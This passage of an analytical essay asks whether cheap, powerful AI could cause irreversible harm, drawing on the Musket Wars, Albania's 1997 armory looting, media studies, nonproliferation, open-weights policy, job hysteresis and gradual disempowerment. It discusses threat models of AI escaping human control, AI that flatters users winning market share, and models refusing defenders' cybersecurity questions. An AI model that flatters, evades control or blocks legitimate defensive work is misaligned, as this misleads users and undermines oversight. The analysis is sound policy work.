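Nobody counted the dead in the Musket Wars, so the figures are estimates. Keane writes that as many as 20,000 people may have died as a direct or indirect result, and Te Ara's *The musket-wars period* calls about 20,000 likely. Watters, in *Musket wars*, says tens of thousands. NZHistory puts the total population at perhaps 100,000. If 20,000 of 100,000 people died, that was a fifth of the population over about two decades. This is a larger share than the 15% in Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation, though he applies it to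 the whole world.

Historians dispute how much of this the guns caused. RNZ's *The Musket Wars* quotes the historian Paul D'Arcy, who points out that warriors across the Pacific learned to rush musketeers who were reloading. Another historian, Angela Ballara, argues that the wars grew out of older grievances and customary obligations. Potatoes may also have mattered, because they fed war parties on long campaigns. A reasonable reading is that muskets let people act on existing motives at a greater distance and with more deaths, which would still be a serious effect.

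The wars died down in the 1830s, when most tribes had guns. Equal arms probably helped, but so did exhaustion and the spread of Christianity, and it isn't possible to tell from the record how much each contributed. Tribal boundaries didn't return to where they had been before the wars. According to Te Ara, the Native Land Court later fixed them as they stood in 1840, so a military lead that had lasted perhaps a decade became permanent legal ownership of land.

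### Albania's open armories

In Albania, the state failed before guns became free. By 1996 a large part of the population had put money into pyramid schemes, which pay early investors with the deposits of later ones. At their peak, the schemes owed nearly half of the country's yearly GDP. They began to collapse in January 1997, protests turned into revolt, and soldiers and police deserted. In March, crowds emptied the army's depots. The usual estimate is that they stole about 550,000 weapons, or about one for every six people in a country of just over three million, though some estimates are higher.

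The IMF economist Christopher Jarvis estimated that some 2,000 people died, or about one in 1,600. The disaster was brief. The UN authorised an Italian-led force of about 7,000 troops, which arrived in April. Albania held an election at the end of June, the opposition won, and the troops left in August. Twelve years later the country joined NATO.

By 2005 the authorities had recovered more than 200,000 of the weapons. Smugglers had taken many of the others to Kosovo, where the weapons helped arm a rebellion against Serbia in 1998. Albania's state could recover without getting most of the guns back because most people who had taken one didn't want to fight the new government.

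Since the guns didn't cause the collapse, Albania's case is weak evidence on whether a cheap weapon can bring down a working state. It is better evidence that a state can re-establish itself while people still have the weapons, at least when it has outside help and no armed group is strong enough to replace it.

### Printing, radio and the mobile internet

Economists have measured the effects of new media across hundreds or thousands of places. These effects are hard to isolate because places that get a medium early also differ in other ways. A city with a printing press in 1500 was probably richer and more literate than one without, and might have become Protestant even without the press. The best studies therefore look for something that affects who gets the medium but has no other plausible connection with the outcome.

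Jared Rubin (2014) estimated that having a printing press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. To separate the effect of the press from that of a city's existing religious views, he used distance from Mainz, the German city where Gutenberg began printing around 1450. Early printers had mostly learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle and tended to set up fairly close by, so a city near Mainz was more likely to have a press for reasons unrelated to religion. Rubin's estimate uses only the differences in which cities had presses that distance from Mainz explains. The method fails if cities near Mainz leaned toward Protestantism for other reasons. Rubin adjusted for several, including distance from Luther's home city of Wittenberg, but nobody can rule out all of them. Some cities with presses also stayed Catholic, including Venice, one of Europe's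 largest printing centers.

Hills block radio signals, so two otherwise similar villages at the same distance from a transmitter can get very different reception. Researchers have used these differences to measure the effects of radio. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) did this for RTLM, a Rwandan station that started in 1993 and urged its listeners to kill Tutsi during the 1994 genocide. He compared reception with the number of people later prosecuted in each village, and attributed about 10% of the participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Militia violence also rose in villages next to those with good reception, which suggests that people who heard the broadcasts recruited others.

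The political scientist Scott Straus argued earlier that the station's importance was exaggerated, because its range was limited and most of the perpetrators he interviewed said other people had recruited them in person. The two findings are compatible, because if radio accounts for a tenth of the participation, officials, soldiers and neighbors could account for most of the rest.

Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) used similar differences in signal strength to study radio in Germany, where its effect on Nazi support reversed within a few years. While the democratic government controlled political news on the radio, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with good reception. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and the Nazis took over the broadcasts, radio helped them in the next election and later encouraged people to denounce Jews. Their propaganda worked best where antisemitism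 had a long history and backfired where there had been little. Radio's political effect in Germany therefore depended on who controlled it and what listeners already believed.

Mobile internet is the closest of these cases to cheap AI because it gave individuals around the world a new ability. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with maps of 3G coverage from 2008 to 2017. They followed each region over time to test whether approval of the government fell more where coverage grew more. As a further check, they used lightning, which damages equipment and so slows network construction but shouldn't otherwise affect people's opinions of their leaders.

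On average, 3G lowered approval of government, but only where the internet was uncensored. The effect was larger where the government censored newspapers and television. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Some of the loss of trust was deserved, because people with 3G coverage were more likely to notice when the Panama Papers and other leaks exposed corrupt politicians. A fall in approval is hard to count as damage when it happens because citizens are better informed.

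All these studies compare places that had more of a medium with places that had less, so they can't detect effects that reached everywhere at once. If very powerful AI became available to the whole world in the same month, this kind of research would have no places with less access to use for comparison.

### The weapon that did not spread

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a study listing eight countries that might have them within ten years, with many more to follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, recounts this in the magazine Asterisk. Only four of the eight built a bomb, and one, South Africa, later dismantled its six bombs. About a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, had seriously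 considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on.

The physical bottleneck in building a nuclear bomb was the fuel, plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which comes from large plants that inspectors can watch. But this can't fully explain why more countries didn't build one, because North Korea and Pakistan did so with modest means. Robichaud argues that most governments could have built a bomb and decided it wasn't worth it. Alliances with a nuclear power protected many of them without a bomb of their own. Export controls, sanctions and the threat of air strikes made pursuing one harder and riskier, and over time most leaders came to see little use for the weapons. Much of this system came late. The 1968 treaty against proliferation was weakly enforced, and exporters tightened their rules only after India tested a device in 1974.

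Bomb fuel was so hard to make that only states could build nuclear weapons, and most of the states that could build them chose not to. Robichaud counts two dozen countries that keep some ability to build a bomb but don't have one. Nine others have built one, so nearly three-quarters of the roughly 33 capable countries have held back. That is a good result among 33 governments that other governments can watch, reassure and threaten. If a billion people had a dangerous capability on their own computers, the same rate of restraint would leave more than 250 million who did not hold back.

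AI may have its own bottleneck in the computing power needed to train frontier models, which is why some people propose controls like those on nuclear weapons. The parallel is weaker for models that already exist. McNamara worried that costs would fall by a factor of two to five over a decade or more, while the cost of a given AI capability has recently fallen by a factor of five to ten in a single year. Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, whereas a government can give up its bombs.

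### Was uneven access the real problem?

Unequal access to guns seems to have made the violence in New Zealand worse. Ngāpuhi did the most damage while they had far more guns than their neighbors, and the Moriori, who had none, suffered most. Métraux describes several similar cases in South America. Among the Chokleng of southern Brazil, jealous tribesmen wounded or killed the first owners of steel axes, and other tribes attacked to get the axes. The Conibo, on the Ucayali River, threatened to kill a missionary unless he stopped giving tools to anyone else.

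The closest thing to an experiment took place in eastern Bolivia, where the ethnographer Allan Holmberg gave axes to some of the Siriono and watched what happened. The owners got about six palm hearts in the time one used to take, planted more and began to trade their surplus. They also collected far more honey, which they fermented, and at the drinking parties people without axes insulted and beat people who had them. The band broke up. By contrast, the Tupari of Mato Grosso told another ethnographer that relations had improved once everyone could feed a family. But the men had earned their axes by tapping rubber, and they brought home diseases that killed much of the tribe.

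These cases suggest that a powerful tool is especially dangerous while some people have it and others don't. They don't show that giving it to everyone is safe. Muskets kill one person at a time, and fortifications offered some protection, so a tribe that got guns could defend itself. None of these cases shows what happens when everybody has a tool with no good defense against it. Equal access also usually came after a period of unequal access, so their effects are hard to separate. Albania comes closest to skipping that period, and its death toll was proportionally far lower than New Zealand's, but it also had foreign troops and a quick election.

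Control over supply mattered as much as who owned the tools. Jesuit missionaries in the Amazon set up forges to attract people who needed their axes repaired, some from more than 200 leagues away. Fear of losing the forge held back revolts for a long time. The Piro killed their priest only once they were sure they could work his forge without him. A company that rents out its AI has a similar hold over its customers until they can run an equally good model themselves.

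### What the analogy leaves out

People remember these cases because they were dramatic. Sharp's study also appeared in a 1952 casebook, *Human Problems in Technological Change*, whose chapters on wagons among the Papago of Arizona and hybrid corn among farmers in New Mexico are much less famous. The share of such changes that end badly is unknown, and we can't estimate it from seven selected cases, because a list of disasters would look the same even if most sudden tools caused little trouble.

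Colonial pressure was also present in the axe and musket cases. Métraux claims that the axe arrived without other contact in his three main examples, but this is hard to accept for the Yir Yoront, whose axes came from missionaries who also taught religion and assigned work. Elsewhere, new diseases and settlers came along with the tools. Some of the harm that observers blamed on steel probably had these other causes. This makes the cases less alarming as evidence of what a tool like AI would do by itself, though cheap AI could also arrive during a war or an economic crisis.

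None of these tools could think or act. Ngāpuhi owned muskets for at least a decade before they could use them to conquer their neighbors, because they needed more guns and had to learn how to fight with them. That delay gave others time to respond. The delay might be much shorter with AI, because it can supply the know-how and an AI agent can do the work itself. But it could also help defenders, because unlike an axe, it can advise people on how to live with the new technology.

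Every society that recovered also had outside help. Albania had Italian troops and the UN, and the people of Edward River had a store, a government and a regular supply of the goods they had come to depend on. Such help depends on the rest of the world working normally, which could not be assumed if a change reached every country at once.

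## Would society have time to adapt?

Most of New Zealand's tribes eventually got muskets, but some lost their land before they had enough. Researchers disagree about whether powerful AI would give people decades to respond or only months. This is partly because some are describing how fast companies can improve a model, while others are describing how fast institutions such as hospitals can change the way they work, which is much slower.

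### Decades or months

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's effects to take decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. A model that passes the bar exam is still at the first stage, because answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to benefit factories fully because their owners had to reorganise the work around electric motors.

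This forecast doesn't require AI progress to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a model can't get past limits in the outside world by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

They also think slow adoption holds back invention, because AI now has to learn from real use, as self-driving cars did. But *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of their work, says an AI that became superhuman at coding might develop general skills that let it advance in other areas with little feedback from real use.

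AI research may be an exception to slow adoption, because the company that builds a model can start using it at once. Chan and colleagues cite two measures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic made these measurements itself, but they suggest that an organisation can change quickly when its staff build the tool and its main product is software.

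Chan and colleagues argue that automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion. Better AI adds more and better researchers, but new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The outcome depends on the balance between these effects, which is measured by a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. If research is fully automated, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

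Using average estimates from three areas of AI research, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

AI would then improve more than ten times as fast as it does now, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

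The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on computing power mixed. The calculation gives society good reason to prepare for a tenfold acceleration, but it can't reliably predict when one would come.

Even then, the rest of the economy might not change ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back other technologies, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor believe. But Chan and colleagues worry that AI could speed up some threats more than the measures against them. Dangerous abilities could also arrive in a bad order, for example if models that are good at biology came before adequate safeguards. In computer security, they think defense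 might keep pace with attack, though slow human procedures could delay defenders.

### How fast firms adopt AI

The best regular data on business use of AI come from a survey that the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American firms used AI, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. Weighting firms by number of employees raises that figure to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI.

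Long-run comparisons are risky because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, under the old question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

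Firms have also become better at predicting their own use. In a government study reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, firms expected the share to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%.

Individuals adopt AI faster than their employers do. Allen reports that about 41% of people in another survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. But a person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. Narayanan cites an earlier estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

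Because so few hours are involved, the economic effect is small. Narayanan puts the resulting increase in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. So far, adoption by firms looks much more like Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast than like a sudden transformation.

### Attackers can skip the slow stages

Attacks may spread faster than legitimate uses of AI. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that an attacker doesn't have to go through organisational adoption. A hospital that wants to use an AI agent has to buy it, check that it protects patient records, connect it to old software and train staff. Someone who wants to attack the hospital can download a model and try it the same evening. The attacker can also tolerate more mistakes, because a failed attack can usually be tried again, whereas a mistake by the hospital's model may harm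 a patient.

Attackers would have an advantage even if they adopted AI at the same rate as defenders. Suppose 5% of businesses and 25 of 500 criminal groups, also 5%, start using a powerful new model in its first month. If each of those 25 groups attacks 100 businesses at random, about 2,375 of the 2,500 attacks would hit businesses that don't have the model. Attackers who choose their targets would do even better.

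Criminals have their own bottlenecks. A gang still has to collect and launder a ransom, and a would-be bioterrorist needs a laboratory. Slow adoption of AI in the economy is therefore weak evidence of how soon attacks will increase. It helps protect accountants' jobs, but it may also mean that hospitals get defensive AI late.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues for using the adaptation buffer to prepare instead of trying to keep dangerous models scarce indefinitely. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever model is most capable at the time. Training one takes more and more computing power, so a government that wants to follow progress toward AGI can concentrate on a few huge data centers. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able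 to help a novice attack a power grid. Reaching it gets cheaper every year, so a government that wants to restrict it has to watch more and more people.

As an analogy, Toner imagines a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

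For misuse, she therefore recommends delaying the spread of a capability a little and using the delay well. Defenders are ready in time if:

time needed to build defenses < date of wide availability − date of clear warning

Forecasting can also give society more time to adapt, by warning of a capability before any model has it. Uplift trials can provide this warning by showing that models are approaching a dangerous level. Toner judged that the warning had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens, and that work on countermeasures should start. She suggested stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing drugs that work against many viruses.

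Toner also describes how her strategy could fail. If several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Even with only one threat, the buffer could be too short or the repairs too difficult. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. She doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience with that problem.

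An intelligence explosion would make the buffer hard to predict. If frontier developers and open-model developers all sped up tenfold, a four-month lag between them would shrink to about 12 days, while hospitals would still install updates at their old pace. If only the leading companies sped up, everyone else might get more time, but those companies would be much further ahead of the rest of society.

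### Four months in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. We can now estimate how long a head start this programme, called Project Glasswing, gave them.

Suppose a participant found a serious flaw in early April. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives developers 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Customers then have to install the fix. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% were still open after a year. The table applies these delays to the April flaw.

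| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early April 2026 | A participant reports the flaw to the developer |
| Early July 2026 | The developer releases a patch at the end of the 90 days |
| August 2026 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| End of August 2026 | Half of the affected systems have the patch |
| July 2027 | About 8% still don't have it |

Many developers are faster than this, and phones and browsers often update themselves within days. The slowest organisations are the bigger problem. If organisations had repaired half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, only about 1% would have been open after a year. Instead, 8% were still open, which suggests that some organisations hardly patch at all and that another month or two of delay would help them little.

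Open models have caught up with Mythos Preview on at least one skill. In Anthropic's own test on Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview, so defenders had about four months to prepare before open models gained that skill. Newer closed models are still well ahead at long, multi-stage attacks, which gives defenders more time to prepare for those.

The effect of the head start is harder to judge. The sharp rise in Microsoft's monthly fixes between March and September suggests that developers were finding and repairing far more flaws. But other AI tools were improving over the same months, so Glasswing can't account for all of the increase, and customers may not have installed the patches Microsoft released. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended.

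### Gaining time and using it

Governments and companies can limit who gets dangerous AI, give defenders early access, or make society better at withstanding attacks. They can combine these approaches, but each places different burdens on different people.

| Approach | What it could gain | Main cost | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Probably months for a fixed capability | Surveillance, licensing and lost legitimate use | Chip makers, AI developers and rival governments |
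| Staged release | Time until another developer catches up | Some defenders go without | The company that has the model |
| Resilience | Less damage whenever a capability spreads | Public money and years of work | Many agencies, firms and local governments |

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed strict limits on access in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. As Toner summarises their plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect model weights from theft, and technical safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks. She thinks each measure could be useful, but not for keeping a fixed capability scarce forever. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they are much better suited to limiting who can build a data center with hundreds of thousands of them.

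Kapoor and Narayanan expect any attempt at permanent restriction to become increasingly intrusive. A government would need power over open-weight releases and even over paid access to closed models to enforce it. They are particularly wary of measures that precede evidence of harm, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass the usual democratic process. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the rules, and online banking came to rely on encryption.

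Narayanan adds that restricting access makes a shock more sudden when the restriction fails. Whether it does depends on how people use the delay. Hospitals that spend an extra year repairing their systems will face a smaller shock, but if they relax because access seems under control, they also miss the small early attacks they might have learned from.

Staged release is much easier to enforce, since one company can decide whom to serve, but it stops working once a competitor offers the same ability to everyone. It can also keep the model from people who need it. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, several security researchers have complained that the restrictions on Anthropic's models stop defenders from asking about cybersecurity, even when they are investigating an attack. Vetting defenders in advance would help, but the company would have to seek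 out hospitals and small software projects itself.

Resilience helps no matter who has the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts adaptive measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. For a ransomware attack on a hospital, police who track down gangs might stop the attempt, a patched network might stop the break-in, and paper records and tested backups would let doctors keep working if both failed. Resilience is less brittle than a ban because no single failure lets all the harm through.

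Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Companies improved their software, paid people who reported flaws and got better at patching, and governments didn't restrict computers. Tools called fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it, already found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard equipment for defenders. This is encouraging, but unlike a fuzzer, an AI agent can also plan and carry out an attack.

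Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience gets less attention than bans because it requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of organisations to act, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. They call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. Their preferred approach is therefore also hard to enforce, since nobody can make every water company hire a security expert before the next model comes out.

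### The fight over open weights

Kimi K3, a Chinese model, turned this into a political dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model unsettled Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the Trump administration was then reported to be reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days after that report, on July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published a letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

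Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains a letter that had more than 270 signatories by August 3, including OpenAI and Google. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, prevent dependence on a few suppliers and give defenders models as capable as the attackers'. They also want outside researchers to be able to examine models for weaknesses. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they don't think this justifies a ban. Tom's Hardware notes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so they had a commercial interest in cheap open ones.

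Anthropic didn't sign, and Dario Amodei replied on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never asked for a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

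His proposals suit Anthropic too. *Cui Bono*, a commentary on the dispute, points out that controls on chips and distillation protect the money a company has invested in its own models. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic itself argued against government restrictions in June, when Washington cut off access to one of its models.

The two sides are closer on distillation than the public argument suggests. The signatories defend it as an ordinary technique but accept targeted action against unlawful copying. Amodei says distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, making distillation harder could lengthen the buffer without banning any model. Companies would first have to recognise customers who spread their purchases over many accounts.

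Mandatory testing would give society more time to adapt only if someone could stop the release of a model that failed. An American testing requirement wouldn't have applied to Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3 from China. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

Official policy has mostly favored open models. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 told federal agencies to encourage them, and China's State Council called for support of open-source AI the following month. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork unless their models pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights. The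 European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but this wouldn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

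## Which of these changes could not be undone?

A government can repeal a bad law about AI, but it can't bring back people killed in an attack or recall a model that strangers have downloaded. Changes can be irreversible for physical, economic or political reasons, or because people can't forget what they have learned.

| Kind | Example | What reversal would take | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
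| Physical | People who died in a pandemic | Impossible | Nobody needs to |
| Physical | Published model weights | Deleting every copy | Anyone who keeps one |
| Economic | A profession that stopped training beginners | Years of teaching, and employers who will pay for it | Firms that find AI cheaper |
| Political | Rulers whom nobody can remove | An election, a revolt or a foreign army | The rulers and whoever controls the weapons |
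| Knowledge | How to train a powerful model | Destroying the records and waiting for the experts to die | Any state or company that keeps the knowledge |

Published weights are hard to recall because the recall fails if even one person keeps a copy. If 10,000 people have a copy and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that they all do is about 0.005%. But a surviving copy can become less dangerous. Once developers have fixed the software flaws that a 2026 model can find, and customers have installed the fixes, the model is much less useful to an attacker.

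Knowledge usually lasts, but a society can lose it if only a few people have it. Hardly anyone except palace scribes used the script of Mycenaean Greece, so after the palaces fell around 1200 BC, Greeks lost the script and did without writing for about four centuries. In the 2000s, the American nuclear weapons program found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a material it had produced in the 1980s, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left. Relearning the process took years and tens of millions of dollars. Thousands of people know how to train AI models, and much of the method is in published papers, so society is unlikely to lose this knowledge without a much wider collapse.

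### Why a job may not come back

A system shows hysteresis if it doesn't return to its earlier state when the cause of a change goes away. Suppose a firm pays workers $50 an hour, and AI that could replace them costs $60 an hour, so the firm keeps its workers. When the price of AI falls to $40, the firm switches. If the price then returns to $60, workers' wages are again lower than the price of AI, but the firm would have to train new workers. If training costs $60,000 per worker and each stays for 2,000 hours, training adds $30 to the cost of each hour. The firm therefore returns to human workers only if AI costs more than $80. When AI costs between $50 and $80, the firm may be using either people or AI, depending on which it used before.

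Preventing job losses can therefore take a much smaller tax than reversing them. With AI at $40, a tax of just over $10 an hour would have kept the original workers in their jobs. Once they have gone, the firm will train new ones only if the tax is more than $40.

AI prices mostly fall, so few firms may want to go back to employing people for the work. The lost skills would matter if AI failed or became unavailable, as two of Anthropic's models did for everyone in June 2026. A firm that had dismissed its staff and relied on one of those models would have needed another quickly.

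The $80 threshold would also rise if nobody was left to teach beginners. In a profession of 40,000 people with 40-year careers, 1,000 people might start and 1,000 retire each year. If employers stop hiring beginners for ten years, 30,000 people remain, all with at least ten years' experience, so the profession may look more productive than ever. After 30 years, 10,000 remain, all within a decade of retirement. After 40 years there are none, and the profession could not recover quickly, however expensive AI became.

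*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) explains why firms might not notice that they are losing expertise. Managers see plausible AI output and conclude that AI has replaced their employees' skill, so they hire fewer beginners. Meanwhile, checking the AI's work takes more and more effort, and nobody passes on practical knowledge. The paper has no new data and relies mostly on software development. It cites a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on their own large projects but believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence about productivity today, but it shows that skilled people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

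Employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, as we would expect if training routes were starting to close, though the fall may have other causes. Closed training routes can also reopen. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because hackers might disable GPS. There were still manuals and people who could teach from them. AI tutors might also make retraining faster.

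*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a society-wide version called "irreversible entanglement". Essential infrastructure comes to depend on AI so heavily that removing the AI would risk collapse, and people no longer have the skills to take over. This happens through small decisions, each of which saves time or money.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how such decisions could add up. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI rebelling or anyone staging a coup. People influence economies, cultures and states deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they can't run without human participation. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

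The argument starts with the economy. About 60% of American GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so firms mostly employ people to make things that people want. If AI does the work, wages shrink and workers eventually spend less. More and more of the economy might then serve AI systems, for example by building data centers. At first people could get richer in absolute terms while their share of economic power fell. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy.

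Culture has depended on people too. Ideas needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could remove that limit because they can produce ideas, spread them and respond to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The character spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it, though this did little harm.

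States have depended on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The intelligence curse and automated armies would weaken that dependence. Laws that AI systems write and interpret could become too complicated for people to challenge without help from more AI.

Each loss makes the others harder to correct. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Giving voters more power over the state instead would also give more power to whatever shapes their opinions, which may increasingly be AI. Meanwhile, companies can spend their profits lobbying against limits. Competition also discourages restraint, because a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

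Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible". They recommend tracking this loss, for instance by measuring what share of major corporate decisions AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight and taxing AI revenue, but expect such limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

### From hard to reverse to irreversible

Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the process would be hard to reverse, because people would be trying to correct it with tools that were getting weaker. Calling it irreversible is a much stronger claim, because it means that nobody who wanted to change course would have enough power left to do so.

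*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, argues that people would still own the capital, so they would receive all income if AI systems earned no wages. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. The disagreement is partly about growth rates. If businesses that answer to no person start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 15% a year while everyone else's grows by 5%, they will have about half of the total after 50 years. If people's own AI systems can invest equally well for them, the share stays at 1%.

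But owning things doesn't guarantee control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which had great wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Formal authority can also become empty. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide what the money pays for. British monarchs lost that power through open struggles, though, including a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II.

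*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions how the heads of leading governments and AI companies could lose power if their AI was aligned, meaning that it did what they intended. These few dozen people could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree among themselves to stop. The paper puts the disempowerment of everyone, despite aligned AI, at roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate is a guess, but the reasoning is persuasive. Even if it is right, a few dozen people would still be in charge, and everyone else might have no way to remove them.

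Even without a conspiracy, competition could make it difficult to stop the spread of AI that flatters people and plays down distant risks. The notes describe a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models. Customers prefer the flattering AI, so companies sell more of it, and people who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority.

A slow process at least gives people time to respond, and to use AI to help them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out organised opposition and differences between countries. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get limits on AI. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, might also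 take a different path from the United States or China.

The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. But the screenwriters won rules on the use of AI while the studios still needed writers, so resistance probably has its best chance early.

People might not resist if AI changed what they wanted. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so they may never feel they have lost anything. This is possible but hard to test, because people who had freely changed their minds would look much the same. Measures such as the share of decisions made by AI would help, since they don't depend on anyone feeling a loss.

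The published arguments support the conclusion that most people's influence would get harder to restore the longer they waited, and that many of them might never regain it. They don't establish that disempowerment would be irreversible for all of humanity.

### Could a regime last forever?

A group that took power deliberately might be able to keep it much longer than any past ruler. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI that could do every human task would make it technically possible to preserve a regime's goals for millions of years or more.

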